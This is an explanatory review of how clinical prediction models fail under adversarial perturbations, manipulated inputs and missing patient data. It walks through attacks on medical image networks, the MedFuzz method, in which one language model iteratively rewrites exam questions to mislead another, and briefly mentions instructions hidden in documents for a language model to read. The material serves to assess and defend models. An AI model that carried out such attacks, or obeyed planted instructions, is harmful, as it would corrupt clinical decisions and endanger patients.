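|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 91.0 | 94.9 | 87.6 |
| Invisible perturbation, white-box | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Invisible perturbation, black-box | 0.01 | 15.1 | 37.9 |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9 | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| Patch cut from an ordinary image | 78.5 | 92.1 | 67.5 |

Under the invisible white-box attack, the networks misclassified every image with an average confidence of 100%, so abstaining when confidence was low would not have helped. The ordinary patches did much less harm than the computed ones, so covering part of the image explains little of the damage.

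The black-box results probably overstate what an outsider could do, because the substitute network had the same architecture as its target. However, the preprint argues that most successful medical image networks use one of a few standard architectures, so an attacker might guess correctly.

### Whether ordinary artefacts are as dangerous

Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, attacked DenseNet121, an image network they trained to sort chest X-rays into COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal. A one-step attack at ε = 0.021 reduced accuracy on 150 films from 89.3% to 62.0%. Normal films fared worst, with accuracy falling from 78% to 42%. Gabriel and Yusuf point out that scanner calibration, JPEG compression and transmission faults change pixels by similar amounts, and conclude that clinical systems may already be at risk in routine use.

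The linear example shows why this does not follow. The damage came from the direction of the change, and 0.021 describes only its size. In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) write that adversarial noise has a "near-zero probability of occurring by chance". Gabriel and Yusuf could have tested their claim by adding random noise of the same size or by compressing the films, but they report neither control.

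Gabriel and Yusuf tested 15 evenly spaced strengths from 0 to 0.3. The smallest above zero was 0.021, so it is not a threshold, and accuracy may have started to fall at a much lower strength. Accuracy was slightly higher, at 64.0%, at the next strength, 0.043, which shows how imprecise a test with 150 films is. They acknowledge that a white-box attack may overestimate the real risk and that training on only 600 films may have led to overfitting.

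One of Gabriel and Yusuf's attempted defences gives a better reason to worry about ordinary defects. Blurring the attacked films lowered accuracy further, to 34.7%, about the same as guessing among three classes. They think the blur destroyed fine texture that the network needed. If so, blur from a patient moving could cause the same failure without an attacker, but confirming this would require blurring the clean films too. Another defence, a majority vote over five flipped or shifted copies of each film, raised accuracy to 72.7%. They also describe a brief round of adversarial training but give no result for it.

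### Heart recordings and tables

The advantage of an attack over random noise grows with the number of inputs. In a linear model with n equally weighted inputs, the worst-case change moves the score √n times as far as a typical random change of the same size. This ratio is 100 for the 10,000-pixel image. A ten-second ECG with twelve leads and 500 readings a second contains 60,000 numbers, so the ratio is about 245. For a patient record with 25 values, it is only 5.

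By this measure, ECG models should be very vulnerable, but attackers face practical limits. The gradient method can add jagged jitter to an ECG, which a cardiologist may notice and a filter may remove. Restricting the attack to smooth changes would hide it better but leave fewer directions in which to alter the signal. An attacker could avoid computing a new attack for every patient by using a universal perturbation, which *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* describes as a single pattern that can fool a network when added to any sample. Few medical studies have tested these ideas, and the review by Balendran and colleagues includes only about three cases of attacks on physiological signals.

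Finlayson and colleagues note that attacks also work on simple models, including logistic regression. Anyone can work out which entry in a published risk score would move a patient across a threshold. But a reviewer can also identify that entry and check it, which is much easier than checking 10,000 pixels.

An attacker may not need to enter anything false to manipulate tabular data such as billing codes. Finlayson and colleagues cite advice on the Endocrine Society's website to bill for component diseases, such as high blood pressure, instead of metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers would probably refuse a claim for the syndrome. Every code is accurate, but the choice of codes affects the payment, and software could search for such combinations automatically.

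### MedFuzz and attacks on text

Text has no natural equivalent of ε, so attackers have to choose changes that preserve meaning. Finlayson and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which replacing "back pain" with "lumbago" and "alcohol abuse" with "alcohol dependence" lowers a patient's predicted risk of opioid abuse.

*MedFuzz* (Ness, Matton and colleagues, 2024) automated the search by using one language model to attack another. GPT-4 received a medical exam question with its correct answer and added details about the patient, such as income, origin or habits, that were meant to appeal to stereotypes without changing the answer. The target model then answered the altered question, explained its reasoning and rated its confidence in each option. GPT-4 used this response to plan its next attempt, much as a gradient guides an attack on an image. It had up to five attempts per question.

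In one case, the patient was a six-year-old boy with sickle cell disease. GPT-4 added that his family was poor, that his parents were immigrants who used herbal remedies, and that he often visited hospital for minor complaints. It also added that haemoglobin C, a different blood disorder, was more common where his parents came from. The target model then switched its answer to haemoglobin C. The correct answer had not changed, because the blood film still showed sickle-shaped cells, but the detail about the parents' origin was weak but real evidence for the wrong answer and arguably made the question harder.

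Ness and colleagues tested seven models on 1,181 questions. After five attack attempts, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored about the same as the average human examinee (76.6%). Each further attempt lowered scores by less. In 10–20% of successful attacks on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, the model's written reasoning mentioned none of the added details, so a doctor reading it could not have told what changed the answer.

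Some of these successes are probably due to chance, because the attack stops at the first wrong answer. A model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time has a 23% chance of making at least one mistake in five attempts, even if the edits have no effect. Ness and colleagues therefore compared a few selected attacks with 30 control edits each, which had the same structure but different patient details. The sickle-cell attack changed the probability of a correct answer more than any of its controls did. The effects of the other selected attacks were not statistically significant. The overall accuracy figures have no such control.

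Later tests suggest that an attacker may not need a search. *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that misleading context in follow-up messages lowered accuracy by an average of more than 30% relative to the baseline in every model tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) reports smaller drops in lightweight models. False content lowered accuracy by 6.8 percentage points in the open-source models and 8.0 points in GPT-4.1-Nano, while rewording in lay language lowered it by 1.8 and 0 points, respectively.

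Changes in language made without adversarial intent can also reduce accuracy. Gabriel and Yusuf wrote 20 short cases in standard English and in Nigerian Pidgin. Llama 3.1 8B gave three fewer correct answers in Pidgin than in English, and N-ATLAS, a Nigerian model, gave six fewer. The sample is small, but the result supports their concern about routine use better than the X-ray attack does.

People can also attack a system by hiding instructions for a language model in a document. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* describes another attack, tampering with the training data.

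### Whether anyone would attack a clinical system

Finlayson and colleagues argue that incentives for adversarial attacks already exist, particularly in American health insurance. They put medical fraud at $250 billion and describe upcoding, in which providers bill for a more expensive service than they performed, as rampant. If an insurer paid for mole removal only when a classifier confirmed melanoma, a dishonest dermatologist might first submit photographs of other people's moles. If the insurer then started checking that the photographs belonged to the right patient, the dermatologist could add an invisible perturbation to the patient's own photograph.

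Drug companies could have a similar motive if regulators accept an algorithm's reading of scans as a measure of success in a trial. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* adds the case of an insurer that alters mildly positive retinal photographs to avoid paying for surgery. Finlayson and colleagues also imagine a doctor with a more sympathetic motive, who types particular phrases into a record so that an algorithm will approve opioids for a patient in severe pain. In borderline cases, where experts disagree about the diagnosis, a reviewer would struggle to prove that anyone had cheated.

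Balendran and colleagues take the opposite view, that such inputs do not occur in real clinical settings. But they make this remark in their discussion, and their review examined research papers, not incidents or insurance claims.

The manipulation documented in these sources is manual. Finlayson and colleagues cite upcoding and doctors who exaggerated anaesthesia times, but wrote in 2019 that cutting-edge adversarial attacks had yet to be found in health care. The Berkman Klein Center also said in 2019 that adversarial examples had yet to make a significant impact outside research. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence of safety, because a successful attack leaves a normal-looking image and a plausible answer. It is also unclear how often adversarial images would mislead radiologists. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* tested one diagnostic model with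 such images and left their direct effect on radiologists' diagnoses to future work.

The disagreement arises partly because people are considering different systems. A doctor has nothing to gain from a wrong answer when she uses a model to treat her own patient, but she may have a motive to manipulate a model that determines whether she gets paid, and she also supplies its input. The threat seems plausible for payment and approval systems, although entering a false billing code would often be easier than computing a perturbation. For ordinary diagnosis, noise and missing data are more pressing problems.

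Hospitals can guard against some tampering without changing the model. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that scanners compute a "fingerprint" of each file at capture, a short code that would no longer match if someone altered the file. This doesn't affect the model's accuracy, but it can't detect a patch stuck to the camera lens, because the patch is already in the original image. Finlayson and colleagues oppose withholding vulnerable algorithms until they are fully resilient, because the delay might do more harm than good.

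### Attacks as a stress test

Developers can learn from attacks even if nobody would carry one out in a clinic. If no change within ε alters a model's answer, no artefact within ε can alter it either. But a model that gives the same answer under every artefact within ε may still change its answer under some other perturbation within ε, which is the flaw in Gabriel and Yusuf's argument about routine artefacts.

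A failed attack does not prove that a model is safe, because a better search might succeed. Resistance at ε = 0.02 is also weak evidence of robustness to blur and tilt, which can change pixels at the edges of bones or organs by far more than 2%.

Successful attacks can also show what a model relies on. Balli and colleagues compared 93 measures of brightness and texture in 723 pairs of original and attacked CT images. Overall brightness barely changed, but one measure of how unevenly brightness is spread among neighbouring pixels rose by about 35% when one-step attacks on the visibility score succeeded. This suggests that the model was sensitive to fine texture that human observers do not notice.

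### Adversarial training

The best-known defence builds the attack into training. The developer looks for settings that keep the loss low even after the worst allowed change:

minimise over θ: the average over patients of [ maximum over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In each round of training, the developer attacks the current version of the model, then adjusts its weights so that it produces the correct output for the attacked images. A ten-step attack adds ten gradient calculations to an update that would otherwise need one, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computation, but the finished model runs as fast as one trained without attacks.

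The attacks used in adversarial training have to be updated as the model changes. Balli and colleagues first tried retraining on adversarial images generated in advance with the previous version of the model, but this did not make it more robust. They then generated new adversarial images during training and weighted clean and adversarial images equally.

Adversarial training can lower accuracy on clean inputs because it discourages the model from using faint clues. Suppose a disease brightens each of 10,000 pixels by an average of 0.01, while each pixel varies independently by about 0.2 between patients. One pixel is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 varies by only about 0.002, so a model that uses it can classify over 99% of patients correctly. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε = 0.02 can darken a sick patient's image until its average brightness is below that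 of a typical healthy patient. A robust model would have to ignore average brightness and use a clue the attacker can't reverse, such as a clearly visible shadow. If the shadow gives the right answer for only 90% of patients, accuracy on clean images falls from over 99% to 90%.

Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that general-purpose defences materially reduced accuracy, though they sometimes made models easier to explain. In 2026, however, Balli and colleagues found that adversarial training did not significantly change the model's ability to detect and locate the inserts. It reduced the success rate of their slower attack on the visibility score from 52% to 7%, or to 13% when they also trained the model to resist attacks on location.

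That is encouraging, but the images came from one scanner and showed simple inserts in a plastic object. Finding an early tumour may depend more on faint clues. The retrained model also remained vulnerable to larger changes. At an ε of around 0.1, the one-step attack succeeded about 60% of the time.

The 7% figure may also make the model look more robust than it is. The slower attack has no fixed cap on the size of the change, so a failure shows only that the search found no change that worked. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* mentions earlier defences that only made gradients harder to use, and that researchers quickly broke. An attack that does not use gradients would be a useful check.

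Adversarial training also places greater demands on data, because the model has to learn the right answer for slightly altered versions of each image as well as for the image itself. Tamponi and colleagues warn that a model trained on low-quality data can overfit to the attacks used in training, and that testing it with weak attacks can then make it appear more robust than it is.

*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* calls for developers to quantify the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Suppose an ordinary model is right for 90% of clean images and 0% of attacked ones, while an adversarially trained model is right for 87% and 60%. The trained model gives more correct answers overall only if attackers alter more than about 4.8% of the images. A hospital with no attackers would get three fewer correct answers per 100 images from the trained model, unless the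 training also helped it handle ordinary noise. For an insurer checking claims from a suspicious clinic, the share of altered images might well exceed 4.8%.

### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training does not guarantee that a stronger attack will fail. Randomised smoothing can give such a guarantee for small changes. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. If the most common answer has probability p₁ and the runner-up has probability p₂, no perturbation shorter than R can change the result:

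R = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it gives 1.28 and −1.28. With σ = 0.25, the radius is therefore 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32.

This radius limits the length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. It covers a change of up to 0.32 in a single pixel, but only 0.0032 in each of 10,000 pixels. The attack in the linear example changed every pixel by 0.02, so its length was 2.0, more than six times the radius. Covering it with the same probabilities would require a σ of about 1.56, larger than the whole range from black to white.

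More noise increases the radius only if the model can still recognise the disease. Even σ = 0.25 makes an image very grainy and could hide a faint nodule, so smoothing tends to lower accuracy on clean images. Developers usually train the model on noisy copies to reduce this loss. Despite its similar name, the "Gaussian smoothing" that Gabriel and Yusuf tried is a simple blur and gives no guarantee.

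Smoothing also needs much more computation at the time of use. If one run takes 20 milliseconds, 1,000 noisy copies take 20 seconds per film unless the hospital runs them in parallel. Because the system estimates the probabilities from a sample, the guarantee holds only at a chosen confidence level, such as 99.9%. If no answer has a clear enough lead at that level, the system abstains and someone has to read the film without its help.

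## Missing values in patient records

Most models cannot estimate a patient's risk when a value is missing until someone decides how to fill it in or work around it, although they can still process a blurred scan or a misspelt message. The best method depends on why the value is missing and whether that reason will stay the same after training.

### Why values are missing

Doctors order fewer tests for patients who seem well. Results can also arrive too late for the model, and staff may skip fields on forms. Sometimes a whole modality, or type of data, is absent because the patient never had a scan. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* points out that a variable can also be missing for every patient at one centre.

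Clinicians can fill in a missing value by going back to a skipped field or, sometimes, by waiting for a late result. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* describes a case where neither was possible, in which software calculated the risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery while the patient was already under anaesthetic.

### Three types of missingness

Statisticians classify missing values by what makes them more or less likely to be missing. Values are missing completely at random if their absence has nothing to do with the patients, as when someone drops a test tube. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* gives this example and the next two.

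Values are missing at random, a misleading name, if the recorded values fully account for the pattern of gaps:

P(gap | recorded values, missing values) = P(gap | recorded values)

Staff may measure blood pressure less often in younger people. If the record includes age, and people of the same age have similar blood pressure whether or not anyone measured it, then age accounts for the missing measurements.

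Values are missing not at random if, even after accounting for the recorded data, the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself or on something else outside the record. For example, people with high blood pressure may miss an appointment because of headaches, so the highest readings are the most likely to be missing.

The type of missingness depends on what else the record contains. If age weren't recorded, younger people's missing blood pressure readings would no longer count as missing at random. Researchers usually can't determine the type from the records alone, because they would need the missing values to check.

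### Gaps in training and gaps at the time of use

Developers can drop incomplete records from their training data, which statisticians call complete-case analysis. This wastes a lot of data. If each of ten values is independently missing for 10% of patients, only about 35% of patients remain. They may also be unusual, since people with every test result tend to be sicker.

When a patient's record is missing a value, a hospital can collect the value, make no prediction, or predict without it, but it cannot exclude the patient. *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations* (Martin, Bladon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's "ideal performance", when every new patient has complete data, from its "pragmatic performance", when some have missing values. Developers need to know which one they are aiming for, because the best training method depends on it. When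 the model is used, unlike during training, the outcome is not yet known and the software usually has only one patient's record to work from.

### Filling the gap with one value or several

Single imputation fills each gap with one estimate. The crudest version uses the average of the training patients. Regression imputation uses the patient's other values instead:

1. Developers take the training patients who have the value and fit an equation that predicts it from the other inputs.
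2. They store this equation with the model.
3. When a new patient lacks the value, the software calculates an estimate from the equation.
4. The model then treats the estimate as a measurement.

Suppose two inputs each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.4. If a patient has a value of 2 on the second input and is missing the first, mean imputation fills in 0, while regression imputation fills in 0.4 × 2 = 0.8.

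Multiple imputation draws several plausible values for each missing one instead of a single value. In this example, the draws are centred on 0.8 with a spread of about 0.92. In training, developers create perhaps 20 completed copies of the data, fit the model to each and average the coefficients. For a new patient, the software can draw several values, run the model on each and average the predicted risks.

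The extra draws matter when risk does not rise in a straight line. Suppose a patient's missing blood test is equally likely to be low, with a 2% risk of death, or high, with a 38% risk. The correct prediction is the average, 20%. A logistic model given the midpoint of the two test values predicts only about 10%, because its risk curve bends.

### Working around the gap

A missingness indicator is an extra input that equals 1 when a value is missing and 0 otherwise. Developers fill the gap with a constant, such as zero, and the model learns how much to raise or lower the predicted risk for patients without the value. In a simple regression model this shift is the same for all these patients, which may not be enough. If the two correlated inputs above each have a coefficient of 0.7, the second should count for roughly 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.98 when the first is missing, because it partly stands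 in for the first. An indicator alone can't make this adjustment, because it leaves the second input's coefficient the same whether or not the first is missing.

One way to handle missing values is to train a separate model, called a pattern submodel, for each pattern of missing values. Patients without a blood test, for example, get a model trained only on such patients, with its own coefficients. But ten values that may each be missing produce 1,024 patterns, and many will have hardly any patients to train on. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (Stempfle, Matsson and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work that reduces this problem by letting the submodels share coefficients.

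Some tree ensembles need no imputation. XGBoost, a widely used program for gradient-boosted trees, learns a default branch at each split for patients whose value is missing. If the split is on whether a test result exceeds 2, XGBoost tries sending all the patients without a result down one branch, then down the other, and keeps whichever fits the training outcomes better. If a value was never missing in training, XGBoost has no basis for choosing a default. Other tree methods treat "missing" as a separate category.

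Developers can also train a neural network with randomly chosen inputs removed, so that it learns to predict from whatever remains. This suits records that lack a whole modality. Because the removal is random, however, the network does not learn that a missing value in a real record may itself be informative. NeuMiss, another type of network that Stempfle and colleagues describe, builds the pattern of missing values into the model and can use that information, but is harder to interpret.

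The best possible prediction for a patient with gaps is the true frequency of the outcome among patients with the same recorded values and the same gaps. The methods achieve it under different conditions:

| Method | Best possible prediction | Biased prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Regression imputation | Recorded values account for the gaps, and risk rises in a straight line with the missing value | The gaps depend on something unrecorded, or the risk curve bends |
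| Multiple imputation with averaged risks | Recorded values account for the gaps, and both the imputation and prediction models are correct | The gaps depend on something unrecorded |
| Indicator in a simple regression model | The gap shifts everyone's log-odds equally | Other inputs should count more when the value is missing |
| Separate model per pattern | Every pattern has many training patients and a suitable model | The reasons for the gaps change; with few patients, predictions are also unstable |
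| Default branches | The ensemble is flexible and has seen many similar gaps | Patients without the value share a branch with patients of different risk |
| Network trained with random removal | Recorded values account for the gaps | The gap itself is a clue to the patient's condition |

Stempfle and colleagues note that the best possible prediction does not require imputation if the distribution of recorded and missing values stays the same. A flexible enough model can learn that prediction from the recorded values and indicators of which values are missing. However, hospitals cannot count on the distribution staying the same.

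### When a gap is a clue

Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, gives the example of a general practitioner who never orders a cholesterol test because they consider the patient's heart risk low. Patients without a result may therefore do better than patients with a good one. Groenwold also cites a study in which the time of the request predicted death within three years better than the result did for many of the common laboratory tests examined.

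A hypothetical hospital shows how such a clue can fail. Its doctors order a blood test for lactate, which builds up when tissues are short of oxygen, for the 30% of patients who worry them most. Mortality is 20% among those patients and 4% among the rest. A model that uses only whether a doctor ordered the test gives each group the right average risk and ranks patients fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.71.

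The hospital then makes the test routine. Every patient now has "ordered" in the record, so the model predicts 20% for everyone. The true rate is

0.30 × 20% + 0.70 × 4% = 8.8%

The model now predicts 200 deaths per 1,000 patients when 88 will occur, and its AUROC drops to 0.5, no better than chance. The opposite change is more dangerous. If the laboratory's analyser breaks down and doctors stop ordering the test, the model predicts a 4% risk of death for everyone, including patients whose risk is 20%. Patients are as sick as before in both cases, so the change in ordering is a perturbation even though every entry in the record is accurate.

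A model that uses test results as well as whether the tests were ordered can still make poor predictions when ordering practices change. Groenwold simulated 20,000 patients with one predictor that doctors could measure and a hidden one. High-risk patients were more likely to have the measurement. While this pattern lasted, a model with an indicator for missing values had an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.66 for a model developed and tested on complete data, because whether the measurement was missing gave information about the hidden predictor. When every patient had the measurement, the indicator model's predictions were on average about 10 percentage points too high, while those of a model developed with multiple imputation were about 4 points too low.

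In another scenario, half the measurements were missing at random. The indicator model's AUROC fell to 0.54, while multiple imputation scored 0.66, as high as with complete data. The 0.66 is misleading because Groenwold's imputation used the outcome, which nobody knows when the model is used. The model had only one measurable predictor, so without the outcome there would have been no data from which to impute the missing values.

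A model can itself change which tests doctors order. A doctor who learns that cholesterol affects the score may start measuring it in more patients. Groenwold expects this to happen more with a score chart, which shows doctors the variables used, than with software that flags patients in the background. Transparency could therefore make a model less robust if the model depends on ordering habits. A hospital can track how often doctors order each test and recheck the model's calibration when the rate jumps.

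### Simulations that compare the methods

In *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data*, Sisk, Sperrin and colleagues (2022) compared regression imputation with multiple imputation in 864 simulated settings. Their logistic model had two predictors, one of which had missing values, and they varied the share missing from 10% to 75%.

Statisticians usually advise developers to include the outcome when imputing training data, because otherwise a predictor can seem less related to the outcome than it is. Sisk and colleagues found that this advice holds for multiple imputation if every new patient will have complete data. When new patients also had missing values, it was better to omit the outcome from imputation in both training and use, so that the method stayed the same. Regression imputation then did about as well as multiple imputation. Regression imputation did badly whenever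 it used the outcome, because its estimates contain no random variation and so exaggerate the link between predictor and outcome.

Missing-value indicators made little difference unless the gaps depended on the outcome. In that case, if new patients had gaps for the same reason, the indicator improved predictions, even beyond those of a model with complete data. If new patients had no gaps, the indicator made the model underestimate the average risk. This is the reverse of the lactate problem, because here sicker patients were more likely to lack the value. The paper's abstract describes indicators as harmful when missingness depends on the outcome, but that is true only when new patients have complete data.

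*Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* simulated repeated visits by older adults at risk of falls and found no overall benefit from missing indicators. However, its imputation got 45–60% of the yes-or-no values wrong, which is close to guessing and may have affected how much the indicators could help.

In a newer comparison, Martin and colleagues tested complete-case analysis, mean imputation, regression imputation, random-forest imputation and multiple imputation across 240 scenarios with ten predictors. Their main measure was the calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model and below 1 when its predictions are too extreme. According to a standard formula, 897 training patients would be enough for an average slope of 0.9. The median slope was close to that target with complete data. It fell below 0.9 as missing values became more common, most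 of all under complete-case analysis, and fell further when new patients also had missing values.

More data helped, but in some scenarios developers needed up to twice as many patients. As a rough guide, Martin and colleagues suggest dividing the sample size from the formula by the share of patients with complete records. If the formula gives 897 patients and 40% have gaps in their records, developers would need 897 ÷ 0.6, or about 1,500. If 60% have gaps, they would need 2.5 times the original number, which is more than the simulation tested.

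The choice of imputation method mattered less when gaps were less common. In an example based on intensive-care records with 22% of the data missing, the median slope was 0.88 or 0.89 for every imputation method and 0.85 for complete-case analysis, compared with 0.89 when no data were missing. Martin and colleagues and Sisk and colleagues both kept the reasons for gaps the same in training and in use, so their simulations do not test a change in those reasons, which is what breaks the lactate model.

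### Imputation in daily practice

Little research addresses values that are missing when a model is applied to a new patient, according to Hoogland, van Barreveld and colleagues in *Handling missing predictor values when validating and applying a prediction model*. One obstacle to imputing these values is that standard software for multiple imputation generally does not save an imputation model that a hospital can reuse. Sisk and colleagues describe a proposed workaround in which the hospital adds the new patient to the training data and reruns the whole imputation. This takes time and requires access to other patients' records. Nijman, Groenhof and colleagues (2020), in *Real-time handling of Missing Predictor Values when implementing and using prediction models*, consider methods that require such access unsuitable for routine care.

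Nijman (2020) compares mean imputation with a method that personalises each estimate using the patient's recorded characteristics. Such a method can work from stored summaries alone. For 20 predictors with roughly bell-shaped distributions, the software needs 20 averages and 210 variances and covariances to estimate any missing value almost instantly.

*Evaluating the impact of prediction models* recommends imputing missing values in real time rather than leaving the predictor out or inserting the overall average. This requires some other values that are always available. For the nausea model, *Adaptation of Clinical Prediction Models for Application in Local Settings*, a study of surgical patients in Utrecht, lists age, sex, the use of inhaled anaesthetics and outpatient status as available at the start of every procedure.

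Software can also show the doctor how much a missing value matters. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a paper on hospital patients with COVID-19, proposes reporting the range of risks from several imputations along with their average. A range of 9% to 11% would suggest that the missing test hardly matters, while a range of 3% to 30% would be a good reason to order it. *Comparing imputation approaches to handle systematically missing inputs in risk calculators* applies a similar idea to SCORE2, a cardiovascular risk calculator, using data from 359 women in Bern. It presents the result as a first indication, not a replacement for the full calculation.

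One model may need several methods for handling missing values. *Protocol for development and validation of postpartum cardiovascular disease (CVD) risk prediction* proposes treating an unrecorded condition, such as diabetes, as absent. It also proposes missing-value indicators for tests when the decision to order them may be informative, and multiple imputation for values that should be complete when the model is used. Matching the method to the reason for each gap is sensible, but treating unrecorded diabetes as absent can misclassify women who were never tested.

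### Language models and unfinished cases

A language model can answer a question about an incomplete case without any imputation, which makes its handling of gaps harder to inspect. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (*JAMA Network Open*, April 2026), Rao, Esmail and colleagues gave 21 models 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case unfolded in stages. The models first had to list the conditions that could explain the symptoms (a differential diagnosis), then choose tests, give a final diagnosis and plan treatment, with the earlier parts of the case still in the conversation. Medical students marked the 16,254 responses against the manual's answers.

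Rao and colleagues define the failure rate as the share of questions that a model did not answer fully correctly. It was highest for the differential diagnosis, often above 80%, and lowest for the final diagnosis. The article's main text gives no percentage for the final diagnosis, and press accounts disagree. Știrile Pro TV, a Romanian news site, reports error rates above 40% even with full information. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbots miss initial diagnoses 80% of the time* reports failure rates below 40% for every model and as low as 9% for the best. Mass General Brigham, the health system whose researchers led the study, claims all the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with either press report.

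Whichever figure is right, the 80% and the 40% are for different tasks. Listing every plausible condition is harder than naming one, so the difference between the two rates doesn't measure the effect of missing information. Measuring that effect would require asking for the same diagnosis with and without, say, the laboratory results.

The 80% failure rate also depends on strict marking, because a model failed a question if it left out one correct option or included one wrong one. Every model's overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%, which makes sense only if that measure gave credit for partly correct answers. If a model judges each of 15 options correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will still fail 79% of such questions. On the accuracy measure, models scored about 21 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis than on the differential diagnosis, a large gap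 but much smaller than the headlines implied. Iraola Iribarren (2026), for example, reported for Euronews that models fail to produce an appropriate early diagnosis more than 80% of the time, which suggests that the lists were useless when many may have been nearly complete.

Rao and colleagues conclude that language models settle too early on single answers, whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open. The failure rate can't establish this, because a list with one omission counts the same as a single guess, and the study tested no clinicians. The models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which newer ones have since replaced, and the researchers left optional reasoning settings and web search off. On the other hand, the cases are public, so some models may have seen them in training.

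Commenting on the study in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* (2026), general practitioner Susana Manso García notes that written cases leave out the interaction between doctor and patient. A doctor who lacks a fact can often ask for it, while the models received each piece of information in a fixed order.

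## Interpretable models when values are missing

A person can follow the whole calculation of an inherently interpretable model, but only if the patient's record is complete. When a value is missing, developers can fill it in with an estimate, but readers usually cannot trace where the estimate came from. Developers can instead add terms that account for missing values, but these make the model longer and harder to follow.

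### One patient without a haemoglobin result

Suppose a woman arrives at a trauma centre after a motorcycle accident. Her systolic blood pressure is 95 and her pulse is 120. The laboratory has not yet reported her level of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Heavy bleeding can lower this level. Her doctor has three short models, invented for this example, that predict haemorrhagic shock, in which blood loss starves the organs of oxygen.

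Suppose a risk score gives one point each for a blood pressure below 100, a pulse above 110 and a haemoglobin below 10 grams per decilitre. A woman meets the first two criteria, but her haemoglobin value is missing. Two points mean a risk of 30%, but a low haemoglobin would bring her to three points and a risk of 65%. Giving no point for the missing value amounts to assuming that her haemoglobin is not low.

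A logistic regression uses the same three measurements:

log-odds = 4.45 − 0.03 × pressure + 0.02 × pulse − 0.4 × haemoglobin

If the software enters an average haemoglobin of 12.7, her risk is 25%. If it enters a literal zero, her risk is 98%, because the model then describes a patient with no haemoglobin at all. The software could also estimate the value from her blood pressure, say as 2.6 + 0.08 × pressure. This gives a haemoglobin of 10.2 and a risk of 48%. Substituting the estimate into the formula gives the model that the doctor is really using:

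log-odds = 3.41 − 0.062 × pressure + 0.02 × pulse

Blood pressure now counts for twice as much as it does in the printed formula. An imputation equation based on 15 other values would likewise give each of them weight that the printed formula doesn't show.

Suppose a decision tree predicts shock only if a patient's haemoglobin is below 10 and their blood pressure is below 100, and it splits on haemoglobin first. Without a haemoglobin result, a doctor cannot get past the first split. Developers can add a default branch or a surrogate split, which uses another measurement in place of the missing one, but the doctor then has to learn these rules as well as the tree.

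Adding terms for missing values keeps a model's reasoning visible but makes the model longer. In *Interpretable Generalized Additive Models for Datasets with Missing Values*, McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2024) calculate that a model with d inputs has 2d terms if it includes one missingness indicator per input, and d(d − 1) + 2d terms if each missing value can also adjust the weight of every other input. A model with 20 inputs would have 40 terms, or 420 with the adjustments.

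*Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) finds that the choice of imputation method also changes the confidence intervals around a model's interpretations, and recommends multiple imputation. The advice is statistically sound, but several draws from an imputation model are even harder for a doctor to follow than one.

### A survey of French trauma clinicians

Stempfle, James and colleagues (2024), in *Handling missing values in clinical machine learning*, asked clinicians how they would deal with a missing value. They invited 214 people from 29 French trauma centres and received 55 responses, of which they count 20 as complete and 33 as partial, leaving two unexplained. The survey described a patient with no haemoglobin result and showed a risk score, a logistic regression and a decision tree that predicted haemorrhagic shock.

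The researchers told respondents the average haemoglobin for women in the data, 12.7. Almost all of the 23 people who answered this part said this average neither influenced nor supported their decision. One wrote, "I don't see the relevance of giving him an average value." When the software had entered zero, most said they would ignore haemoglobin in the risk score.

Several respondents wanted the software to mark any substitution. One also asked for the uncertainty, so that clinicians could compare predictions with and without the imputed value. Another found a surrogate split acceptable if the software clearly indicated it, but many were unfamiliar with the method and it caused some confusion.

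Stempfle and colleagues conclude that clinicians prefer models that handle missing values natively, without a separate imputation step. The survey answers only partly support this. In their written comments, respondents strongly preferred what the survey called implicit imputation, in which the clinician, not the model, estimates the value from the rest of the record. When respondents marked their favourite methods for each model, they most often chose surrogate splits and mean imputation, at about 35–40% for risk scores and trees, even though nearly everyone had dismissed the mean as irrelevant. Some also chose surrogate splits for the risk score and the regression, where the method has no sound basis, so they may not have understood the options. Fewer than 10% of choices were for multiple imputation by chained equations, the kind of method statisticians tend to recommend.

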